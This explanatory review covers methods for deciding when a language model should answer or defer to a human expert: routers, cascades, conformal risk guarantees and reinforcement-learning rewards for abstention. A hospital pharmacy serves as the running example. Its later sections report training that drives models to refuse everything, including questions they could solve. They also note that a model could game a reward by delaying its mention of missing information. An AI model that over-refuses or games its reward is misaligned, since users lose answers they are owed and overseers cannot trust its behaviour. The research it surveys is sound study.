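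The 62% measures neither the chance that the draft is wrong nor how much deferring would help. A question with costs of 0.16 for the draft and 0.10 for the pharmacist would also score 0.62. If the deferral cost rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the pharmacist still has the lower cost on the first question (0.35 against 0.40) but not on this one (0.20 against 0.16). The router gives both questions the same score, so no threshold can separate them, and the pharmacy would have to retrain the router. A pharmacy whose staffing varies from week to week might do better to predict the two grades separately and subtract the current deferral cost.

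### What consistency theorems guarantee

A surrogate loss is useful only if making it small also makes the real deferral loss small. Researchers call this property consistency and have proved several forms of it. Bayes-consistency means that as the surrogate loss approaches the lowest value any router could reach, the deferral loss approaches its lowest value too.

This form assumes that the router could be any function, whereas a real router might be a small network or a weighted sum of six signals. Mao and colleagues also prove bounds for the kind of router in use. For the surrogate above, the gap between the router's deferral loss and the best possible shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the gap in the surrogate loss. Ignoring constants and a correction for what that kind of router can't express, getting within 0.01 of the best surrogate loss puts the router within 0.1 of the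 best deferral loss. The bound is tighter if the model and the expert are rarely almost equally good choices.

A third property, realizable consistency, applies when some available router has zero loss. This has little relevance to the pharmacy. Every deferral incurs a loss of at least 0.10, so the loss could be zero only if the model were perfect and the router never deferred.

The theorems don't cover most of what could go wrong in practice. They concern the average loss over all possible questions, not the loss on the few hundred the pharmacy has graded. They compare the router with the best router that uses the same inputs, which may still be poor if those inputs don't indicate that the model is weak on transplant patients. They also take the grades as given, so a router trained on a lenient judge's grades can be consistent and still send dangerous drafts.

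The assumptions are harder to meet with more than two answerers. For three, Mao and colleagues' bound requires the costs of any two to add up to at least 1. If the costs are 0.40 for the model, 0.30 for a junior pharmacist and 0.25 for a senior physician, the largest sum of any two is only 0.70. Their result on realizable consistency assumes that at most one answerer is right about any question, but in a pharmacy all three will often be right.

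The experiments used images, not text. In the two-stage tests, which had three experts, the new surrogate raised accuracy on four datasets by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over an earlier one.

### A router for answers copied from a passage

*Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) applied the two-stage approach to text. In extractive question answering, the answer has to be a continuous stretch of words from a given passage. The fixed model was Llama-3.2-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone. The two experts were also models, a small and a large version of ALBERT, which is good at this task but can't do much else.

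For each training question, the program ran the main model and both experts and compared their answers with the correct one. The main model received a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Each expert received a penalty for a wrong answer, plus a fixed penalty whether or not it was right, which was higher for the larger expert. The program then trained a router with 4.4 million parameters, about 0.35% of the main model's size. The router took the question and passage as input, so it could learn which kinds of question each model got wrong.

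With three answerers, each one's weight is the sum of the other two's costs. In the pharmacy example, the costs are 0.40 for the model, 0.30 for the junior pharmacist and 0.25 for the senior physician, so their weights are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70. Dividing by the total gives targets of 29%, 34% and 37%, so the option with the lowest cost gets the highest score. These weights can't be negative.

On three datasets, the router had a much lower deferral loss than random allocation at every fee tested. As fees rose, it used the expensive experts less, and accuracy fell gradually. Montreuil and colleagues also report accuracy comparable to that of the larger Llama-3-8B, with at least four times the efficiency.

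The comparison with three existing routers is more informative than the one with random allocation, which is easy to beat. It used the small ALBERT as the model and the large one as the expert. When the expert was free, all four routers were 84.2% accurate. With a fee of 0.25, the ratio of accuracy to cost was 12.16 for the new router and about 3.4 for the others. A router that sent every question to the expert would get nearly the same ratio as the others (0.842 / 0.25 = 3.37), which suggests that they ignored the fee. But a router can also raise this ratio by deferring very little and accepting more errors, so the ratio doesn't show how accurate the new router remained.

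An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The same loss would work with grades, but the training data would be much harder to collect. Paying a pharmacist to answer every training question would cost far more than running two more models on them.

### Calibrating a signal on 100 answers

A pharmacy without that much data can fit a curve that converts one signal into a predicted grade. The usual method is Platt scaling, a logistic regression with two learned constants. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) applies a version of it to P(True), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct.

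These probabilities tend to cluster near 1, so the method first spreads them out. For a probability s of at least 0.5, it computes t = log(1/(1 − s)), which turns 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. The predicted chance of being right is then σ(at + b), where σ again maps any number to between 0 and 1. For example, with a = 1 and b = −1, a P(True) of 0.90 becomes 79% and 0.99 becomes 97%. The pharmacy could fit the same curve to grades between 0 and 1.

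Fanconi and van der Schaar fit the curve to only 100 answers. Even if all 100 had the same signal and 80 were right, the estimate of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Their version is Bayesian, meaning it uses many plausible curves instead of a single best one. The average prediction is the confidence, and the spread of the predictions is the uncertainty.

The two numbers control a cascade of a small model, a large model and a human expert:

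1. The small model answers. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the question goes straight to the human.
2. Otherwise, if the confidence is above a second threshold, the small model's answer goes out.
3. If the confidence is too low, the large model writes a new answer. This goes out unless its uncertainty is above a third threshold, in which case the question goes to the human.

The system applies no confidence threshold to the large model's answer. If every curve gives the answer a 30% chance of being right, the uncertainty is low and the system sends the answer to the user. A pharmacy should add a threshold here.

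Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the system on four sets of multiple-choice questions, two on school science and two on medicine. They assumed that every answer was either right or wrong. They first compared having the small model check its own answer with having the large model check it, which costs less than having the large model write a new one. The table shows how much accuracy the cascade of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters gained per unit of extra computation, relative to simply replacing the small model with the large one:

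| Questions | Small model checks | Large model checks |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | −4.4% | +118.3% |
| School science, hard | −5.2% | +38.1% |
| US medical exams | −13.6% | +5.6% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | −4.8% | −3.7% |

The standard errors were 9 to 17 percentage points, so only the two gains on school science are clear. On the medical questions, the cascade was no more efficient than using the large model for every question. A pharmacy would have reason to worry about this, although its model would be far stronger than the ones tested.

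In a second experiment, the thresholds changed as the system ran. After each batch of deferred questions, the program compared the true answers with the models' predictions and moved the thresholds to reduce the expected loss. It could do this because it replaced each yes-or-no test with a smooth curve, much as a surrogate does. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone on three of the four datasets, all except the US medical exams.

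The human expert was simulated and always returned the true answer. The loss is defined with a penalty of 0.1 for each deferral, but the formula printed for the updates gives a penalty of 1.1, because it counts a deferred question as a wrong answer and then adds the 0.1. Ignoring any penalty for computation, deferring would then be penalized more than sending a wrong answer, and the updates would push the system towards never deferring. The code may differ from the formula, so this is worth checking before reusing the method. The system also received feedback only on deferred questions, so it had no direct evidence about mistakes in the answers it sent.

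### Letting the small model give up early

Fanconi and van der Schaar's small model can send a question straight to the human, without first passing it to the large model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) measured the benefit of this option over letting only the last model abstain. In their cascades, each model except the last has two thresholds on a single confidence score. The system returns the answer if the score is above the higher threshold, passes the question to the next model if the score is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one.

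Early abstention can save money because models tend to have trouble with the same questions. If the small model's confidence is very low, the large model would often have abstained anyway, after a more expensive attempt.

The researchers compared the two designs on 16 pairs of models and six benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions, trivia and news summaries. They set the thresholds using about 300 examples for each benchmark and tested them on about 1,000. On average, early abstention raised the abstention rate by 4.1 percentage points and produced relative reductions of 13.0% in the cost of computation and 5.0% in the error rate, which fell from 13.7% to 13.0%.

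That is about six extra abstentions for each error avoided. The pharmacy would gain if a wrong answer is as bad as 20 deferrals, but if it is only as bad as 4, the pharmacy would lose unless the computation it saved was expensive.

Zellinger and colleagues also computed an overall loss that combined errors, computation and abstentions, averaged over many possible weights. Early abstention lowered this loss by 2.2% on average. The loss fell by 7.3% on news summaries but rose by 2.0% on trivia. The gains were greatest when computation was weighted heavily and abstentions lightly. A pharmacy would weight them the opposite way, since a few seconds of computation cost far less than a pharmacist's time. No one answered the questions on which the system abstained, so the experiment doesn't show how good the final answers would have been.

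### A limit on the average loss

All of these methods choose thresholds that worked well on past questions. A hospital may want a guarantee about future ones, such as an average loss of at most 5%. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that provides such a guarantee.

The pharmacy takes a set of graded drafts that it didn't use for training. For each possible threshold, it counts a loss of 1 minus the grade for every draft that would go out, and 0 for every question that it would defer. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which

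(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of graded drafts. The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next question, whose draft could be worthless. With 500 drafts and a target of 5%, the total loss can be at most 0.05 × 501 − 1 = 24.05. This is an average of 0.0481 per question, slightly below the target. If the total loss is 19 at a threshold of 0.85, 23.5 at 0.80 and 31 at 0.75, the pharmacy chooses 0.80.

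The guarantee holds even if the signal is useless, though the pharmacy would then defer nearly everything. It requires that each of the 501 questions, old and new, was equally likely to be the new one. It also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any question. Deferred questions count as 0 to meet this second requirement, because if the pharmacist's mistakes counted too, deferring a question she would get wrong could increase the loss. The 5% therefore limits only the harm from the model's answers, not from the pharmacist's.

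Counting deferred questions as 0 also makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Suppose the system sends 40% of drafts, or 200 of the 500. The permitted loss of 24.05 can all come from those 200, an average of 0.12 per answer sent. If every draft is either perfect or worthless, 24 of the 200 could be worthless. If the system sends only 10% of drafts, the permitted average loss rises to 0.48, so the pharmacy could meet its 5% target while sending doctors answers with an average grade of 0.52.

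The target also holds only on average over the sets of 500 drafts that the pharmacy might have collected. An unlucky set can lead to a threshold with a true loss above 5% without the pharmacy knowing.

### A limit on errors among the answers sent

A doctor who receives an answer from the model needs to know how often such answers are wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a guarantee about error rates for judge models, which pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the pair passes to a stronger one, and if none of the judges is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. When a judge does give a verdict, it is guaranteed to agree with people at least, say, 90% of the time.

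For each threshold, the method takes the verdicts that the judge would give on a calibration set and counts those that disagree with people. It then computes the highest true error rate that is plausible given that count. Starting with the strictest threshold, it lowers the threshold step by step as long as this pessimistic estimate stays within the target. The user also sets a tolerance, such as 10%, for the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the guarantee false.

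Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, we accept a 10% chance of missing it, and the judge would give 200 verdicts. Then at most 14 of them can be wrong for the threshold to pass. Allowing 20 errors, exactly 10%, would be too optimistic because the true error rate could easily be higher than the observed one.

Jung and colleagues demonstrated the difference with summaries that people had compared. They used 500 comparisons for calibration, set a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. Their cascade of judges met the target in 90.8% of the splits and gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs. GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of splits when they used the threshold at which observed agreement just reached 90%, and in 42.0% when they trusted it whenever its stated probability was at least 90%. A pharmacy that picks the threshold that met its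 target on past data should therefore expect to miss the target about half the time.

The guarantee holds for any confidence signal, but the judge gives fewer verdicts when the signal is poor. Jung and colleagues measure confidence by showing the judge a few examples of one person's preferences, asking for its verdict, and repeating this with examples from other people. The confidence is the average over five such simulated people. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. On another, the judges tended to withhold verdicts on pairs where people agreed with each other less often (82%, compared with 90% for the other pairs).

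The pharmacy could use the method to set a threshold for its drafts, but the formula treats every answer as either right or wrong. The pharmacy would have to choose a pass mark, the lowest quality that counts as right, and changing it can reverse which drafts the pharmacy should send.

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) also grades answers as pass or fail, but it selects answers from a batch. The method splits the graded answers into two parts, trains a predictor of passing on one and uses the other for calibration. For each new answer, it counts the calibration answers that failed with predicted scores at least as high. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by the size of the calibration set plus 1. If 4 of 500 calibration answers failed with scores that high, the p-value is 5/501, or about 0.01. A low p-value means failing answers rarely score so well.

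The program then selects as many answers as it can while keeping the expected share of failures within the target. With a target of 5%, it can select 40 answers from a batch of 100 if all 40 have p-values of at most 0.05 × 40/100 = 0.02. This procedure guarantees that at most 5% of the selected answers fail, on average over many batches and calibration sets.

One experiment used chest X-ray reports, which are much closer to a pharmacist's reply than trivia answers are. A model wrote a report for each X-ray, and the program CheXbert extracted 14 yes-or-no findings from it and from a radiologist's report on the same image. The model's report passed if at least 12 of the 14 findings matched. The share of failures among the reports the method selected stayed within the target, and 500 reference reports were enough for it to work well. The method selected a smaller share of the good reports than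 of the good answers to general questions.

A report can pass with two wrong findings, and one of them might be what the X-ray was ordered to check. Gui and colleagues note that CheXbert's score may differ from a person's judgement and suggest using human evaluations in future work. They propose that people could handle the reports the method doesn't select, but the experiment didn't include this step.

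A model's quality limits how many answers it can send. On trivia questions with a 5% target, the method selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B.

To compare the three guarantees, suppose that the pharmacy has 500 calibration drafts, each either right or wrong, and a 5% target. Suppose also that the threshold under consideration would send 40% of drafts, both in the calibration set and among new questions. The formulas allow very different numbers of errors:

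| Method | What stays within 5% | How reliably | Wrong drafts allowed among the 200 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Wrong drafts sent, as a share of all questions | On average over calibration sets | 24 |
| Gui and colleagues | Wrong drafts, as a share of those sent | On average over batches and calibration sets | 9 |
| Jung and colleagues | Wrong drafts, as a share of those sent | In at least 90% of calibration sets | 5 |

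The figure of 9 depends on handling questions in batches. If the pharmacy handles them one at a time, each batch contains one question, and the method of Gui and colleagues allows 24 errors, just like conformal risk control. A pharmacy that can take a day or more to reply could collect questions into batches, but urgent ones can't wait. The approach of Jung and colleagues better suits a service that sends each answer as soon as it is ready, though it will defer more questions.

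### Uncertainty about the deferral decision

These guarantees concern the model's answers, but the router can also be wrong about who would do better. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply conformal prediction to the router, so that it can output a set of decisions or a range of values instead of a single decision. In the pharmacy, a set containing both "send" and "defer" would mean that past cases don't show clearly who would do better, and deferring would be the cautious choice. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection. These tasks all have labels, and an equivalent method for free text would need graded answers from both the model and the expert.

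Conformal prediction can replace the trained router. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses it to produce a set of plausible labels for each image. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the image goes to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart. A dermatologist with a modest overall record might still be the best choice if the set contains two kinds of mole that they are good at distinguishing.

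This method needed 840 labels from each simulated expert on a set of skin images, while trained routers needed 8,000. It was more accurate than all of those routers with two of the three models tested. Using fewer labels is attractive for a pharmacy, but the method needs a record of how often each expert confuses one label with another, and written advice has no fixed labels.

### When the questions change

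Every guarantee above assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Suppose that 10% of the pharmacy's calibration questions concerned transplant patients. At the chosen threshold, the average loss was 0.13 on these and 0.039 on the rest, counting deferred questions as 0. The overall loss was 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9 × 0.039 = 0.0481, just under the 5% limit. If the hospital then opens a transplant unit and the share rises to 40%, the loss with the same model and threshold becomes 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.6 × 0.039 ≈ 0.075, which exceeds the limit.

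If only the mix has changed, the pharmacy can set a separate threshold for transplant questions, but it needs enough graded drafts to do so. With 50, conformal risk control permits an average loss of 0.031 on those drafts instead of 0.048. With fewer than 19, no threshold can meet a 5% target, because the extra 1 in the formula is enough to push the bound above 5%, and all transplant questions must go to the pharmacist.

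Separate thresholds don't help if the right answers have changed. After a new safety warning, the model may continue to recommend a drug with the same confidence, and the recommendation would still be correct according to the old grades. The pharmacy then needs new grades, as it does when the provider updates the model.

Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of language models and tested them on answers from another. The judges gave slightly fewer verdicts but still met the target in more than 90% of splits. This is reassuring for cases where different models write the answers. But the questions came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence for how the judges would do on questions from a new hospital unit or about a new drug.

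The guarantee also depends on accurate grades. If the pharmacy sends 40% of all drafts and a judge model grades those drafts 0.10 too high on average, the true average loss can exceed the 0.05 limit by 0.04, even if the questions haven't changed. The most direct safeguard against both problems is for pharmacists to keep grading a random sample of the answers sent. If the average loss in the sample rises above what the target allows, the pharmacy should raise the threshold at once and recalibrate on recent questions.

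## Training the language model itself to defer

The language model can also decide for itself, without a separate router, whether to pass a question to the pharmacist. The prompt can give it this option, or it can be trained to defer.

### Telling a model that it may defer

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested the first option on Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models read descriptions of 50 synthetic patients and, for each description, could choose a diagnosis from a list, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. Each patient appeared four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded evidence, and the prompt didn't reveal how much was missing.

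GPT, Gemini and Qwen didn't all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. When given the complete record, Gemini made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more information half the time, even though there was no more available. Some of the differences may come from the settings, since GPT ran with reasoning switched off and the other two used their providers' defaults. Still, a pharmacy that replaces one model with another could change its deferral policy even if it keeps the same prompt.

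Yang and Wu also gave Qwen a simpler prompt, which offered only a diagnosis or abstention:

| Outcome for Qwen | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the richer prompt, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 earlier wrong diagnoses, nearly always by deferring. But it also deferred on or misdiagnosed 43 of the 105 cases it had got right, and it made some new mistakes. Overall, 29 more of the 200 cases ended without a diagnosis and only 2 fewer ended with a wrong one. Even if a perfect clinician took over every undecided case, the richer prompt would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis were at least 14.5 times as bad as a deferral. No clinician took over any cases, and the dataset doesn't label which ones should go to a clinician.

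Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had requested, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen fact. The requested facts did not make its diagnoses more accurate, as 65% were right after a requested fact and 67% after a random one.

In an earlier test, *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) added an "abstain" option to multiple-choice medical exam questions and used a language model to delete details needed for the answer. Human annotators considered abstention the right choice for 78% of the altered questions they labelled. The model under test abstained on only 13% of the questions where the annotators thought it should, and they agreed with 71% of its abstentions.

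The 71% agreement rate is lower than the roughly 78% a model would have scored by abstaining at random, since abstention was usually right. The percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 49 questions, with 5 of 7 abstentions correct, so they are weak evidence of whether the model picked the right questions. Showing the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely changed how often they abstained, and switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less. Yang and Wu cite a second medical benchmark from 2026, MedQAbstain, on which models also tended to answer when they could have abstained.

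These were all choices from a list. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) concerns free text, but the people and models who could abstain were grading answers, not writing them. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, as their instructions required. The models used the option differently from the physicians and from one another.

### How sure a model wants to be

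A model that is allowed to defer has a threshold for deferring, even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas, served as a robustness check. Each prediction was a choice between two options.

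The test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a statistic, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Because the statistic indicated how reliable such predictions were, the researchers could plot how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the plot and took the accuracy at which the line reached 50% escalation as the model's implied threshold.

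The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if they were certain to be right. Size didn't explain the differences. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a higher threshold than the smaller (81% vs. 56%), but GPT-5-mini had a much lower one than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53% vs. 91%). If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a deferral, the right threshold is 75%, and none of these models was within five percentage points of it.

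The researchers then removed the statistic, so the model had to rely on its own sense of its accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of these cases, and had also escalated 30% when told its accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 percentage points too low for some loan applications and 27 too high for some comments. The method infers what a model "believes" from how it acts, so anything else that makes it escalate less would also look like overconfidence.

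### Stating the costs and teaching the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move the thresholds. They told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. A choice counted as correct if the model escalated when the statistic implied an accuracy below 75% and acted when it implied more:

| What the model received besides the statistic | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
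|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes, while either one alone helped GPT-5-mini. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so small differences between rows mean little. A pharmacy that rents its model can still make an easy improvement by stating the cost ratio in the prompt and leaving reasoning on.

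The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on example responses that worked through the rule in words: take the accuracy from the statistic, multiply the chance of an error by the cost ratio to get the expected cost of acting, and escalate if that is more than 1. Qwen then made the correct choice 98% to 100% of the time with every wording of the costs and on every dataset, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

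When the researchers removed the statistic, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. Qwen still wrote out the calculation but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well this works, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at most of these the exact accuracy hardly matters. Suppose Qwen makes up an accuracy of 80%. At a ratio of 20, it calculates an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4 and escalates, which is also right if the true accuracy is 70% or 90%. At a ratio of 4, it calculates 0.8 and acts, but if the true accuracy is 70%, the expected cost is 1.2 and it should have escalated. At that ratio, its score dropped to between 48% and 68%.

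So the training taught Qwen to do the calculation but not to recognise its own mistakes. The statistic gave the same accuracy for every applicant with a high credit score, so even a model that follows the rule perfectly can't tell which of those applicants it has misjudged. In the pharmacy, the hard part is finding out that the statin draft has a 65% chance of being right. Once a calibrated signal supplies that number, one line of code can compare it with a threshold, and no language model needs to be trained to do it.

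### Learning when to ask from the results of asking

A model can learn more about its own limits if its training shows what happens when it answers and what happens when it defers. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, do this with a system called HILA. Three copies of a language model work on the same question for three rounds. In each round, every copy sees the question, its own latest solution and the other copies' solutions, and chooses one of three actions:

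1. Evaluate: adopt one of the solutions already on the table.
2. Create: write a new solution.
3. Defer: ask the expert, whose solution becomes this copy's output for the round.

The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, minus the cost of the action. Evaluating is free, creating costs a little and deferring costs more. The training program tries all three actions from the same starting point and compares their rewards. Suppose creating costs 0.1 and deferring costs 0.3. These are the rewards in three situations, with the difference from the average of the three actions in brackets:

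| Situation | Evaluate | Create | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert is right | 0 (−0.20) | −0.1 (−0.30) | 0.7 (+0.50) |
| Every action gives a right answer | 1 (+0.13) | 0.9 (+0.03) | 0.7 (−0.17) |
| Every action gives a wrong answer | 0 (+0.13) | −0.1 (+0.03) | −0.3 (−0.17) |

Training makes actions with positive differences more likely and the others less likely. The last two rows have the same differences, so the model learns not to defer a question that nobody can answer, just as it learns not to defer one that it can answer itself. A confidence threshold would defer the question that nobody can answer. HILA can avoid this because its reward depends on whether the expert was right.

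The first part of the training teaches the model when to ask the expert. In the second part, whenever the model defers, the program saves the question with the expert's reasoning and answer, and fine-tunes the model to produce that solution itself. This should reduce how often the model needs to ask.

The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and, in brackets, the share of actions that were deferrals. GSM8K contains school word problems, AMC contains competition mathematics and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

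| Stage | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2% (29%) | 33.3% (24%) | 68.3% (19%) |
| After learning when to defer | 88.4% (26%) | 32.5% (20%) | 70.5% (15%) |
| After also learning from the expert's solutions | 89.9% (17%) | 35.8% (12%) | 73.6% (5%) |

Learning when to defer reduced deferrals by three or four percentage points and left accuracy about the same, apart from a small gain on MMLU. Learning from the expert had a larger effect. The fine-tuned model was also better when it worked alone, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.8% to 82.1%. Some of that improvement may simply come from extra practice, since the training data included GSM8K's training questions.

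HILA had most of its advantage over a single model before any training. Llama alone scored 72.8% on GSM8K and 8.0% on AMC, while untrained HILA scored 88.2% and 33.3% because it had three copies of the model and an expert to consult. The competing systems in the paper had no expert, so their lower scores don't show that HILA defers well.

Yang and colleagues used a language model in place of the human expert in every experiment, with GPT-4o-mini for the Llama models and GPT-4o for the stronger Qwen models. When they tried different models as the expert, better models gave better results. All the answers were numbers, multiple-choice options or programs, which a computer can check.

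The deferral figures are shares of actions, not of questions. With three copies and three rounds, the system can take up to nine actions on one question. If it takes all nine and 17% are deferrals, that averages about 1.5 deferrals per question. These may cluster on a few hard questions or be spread over most of them, and the difference matters a lot to a pharmacist.

### Rewarding a model for noticing what is missing

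Some questions should go back to the person who asked instead of to an expert, because they lack a fact that any answer depends on. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models often detect the missing information but continue anyway. On questions that called for abstention, the models typically identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They used the rest on things like repeated attempts at a solution, and often guessed. Models trained for reasoning were worse at abstaining than versions of the same models without that training.

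The researchers therefore rewarded models both for the right outcome and for stopping soon after they noticed the gap. The reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A judge model finds that sentence. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains correctly, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by putting off any mention of the gap until the end, but in practice the models wrote less and didn't delay.

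They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared this reward with two simpler ones. One rewarded only the right outcome, and the other also penalised every extra token. All three made the models abstain more often when they should. The paper gives the average improvement as 14.7% in its summary and 0.175 in its results, on a scale where 1 means abstaining every time the model should. The rewards differed in their side effects. The new reward shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 0.03. The plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 0.09, and the reward without any penalty lowered it by 0.02. Much of the gain in abstention therefore seems to come from including unanswerable questions in the training and rewarding the model for declining them, while rewarding efficiency mainly saves computation.

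About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which is probably a far higher share than a pharmacy receives. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions. Before using such a model, the pharmacy should check how often the model sends the ward requests for facts that the doctor has already supplied.

### Rewards that produce too much or too little deferral

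Reinforcement learning, which the last two examples use, trains a model to do more of whatever earns more reward, so a small mistake in the reward can produce a model that always defers or never does. The most common reward for reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average and an abstention earns 0, so the model learns never to abstain. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as an incentive to guess.

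If the reward includes the expert's answer, the result depends on the penalty for deferring. Suppose the pharmacist's replies earn a reward of 0.85, and the model's reward estimates for its own drafts range from 0.50 to 0.80. With no penalty, the model defers every question. With a penalty above 0.35, it never defers. It defers some questions and answers others only if the penalty is between 0.05 and 0.35, and this range changes as the model improves.

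Many researchers leave out the expert and use fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering gives an average reward of 2p − 1, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, because p − 3(1 − p) is zero at p = 0.75.

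In theory, adjusting the reward should give any threshold the pharmacy wants. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tested this by training separate models with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. A perfect learner would have thresholds of 0%, 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, so the second model should have abstained only on nearly hopeless questions. Coverage was almost complete at −1, but it dropped abruptly at −0.9 and barely changed at the higher rewards.

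Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for the worst cases, in which a model drifts towards refusing everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −3 and abstaining earns 0. The model is 90% likely to be right on half of the questions and 30% likely on the other half. It should answer the first half, which earns an average of 0.6 per question, and abstain on the second, where answering earns −1.8. If it starts by answering everything, its average reward is −0.6. Because the same parameters control its behaviour on both halves, the penalties on the hard questions also make it less willing to answer the easy ones. If it ends up refusing everything, a chart of its average reward will show a steady rise from −0.6 to 0, with no sign that it could have earned 0.3 by answering only the easy questions.

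A model that has almost stopped answering recovers slowly, because every push on its probability of answering, a, is multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half of the time and only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The same factor also weakens the pull of the penalty that developers usually add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. *KARL* (2026) describes the last stage of such a collapse. Training relies on comparing the rewards of several responses to the same question, and once all the responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the comparison provides no training signal.

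Many programs make this worse by scaling each reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth answers. The answer's scaled reward is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 30. The penalty that the pharmacy chose no longer has any effect, so the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

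Che and colleagues prove their results for simplified models, and they note that an ordinary language model doesn't meet all of the conditions. In their experiments on real language models, within ten training steps the penalty made a model stop answering questions that it could still solve.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Che and colleagues propose to take the decision out of the training. The model answers every question and states how confident it is, and the system applies the threshold later. The training reward has one part for a right answer and one for accurate confidence. If the model states a confidence c, the second part is

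1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the statin draft has a 65% chance of being right. Stating 65% earns 0.77 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.71 and stating 40% also earns 0.71. The model does best by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. In the experiments, this training increased the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the calibration together.

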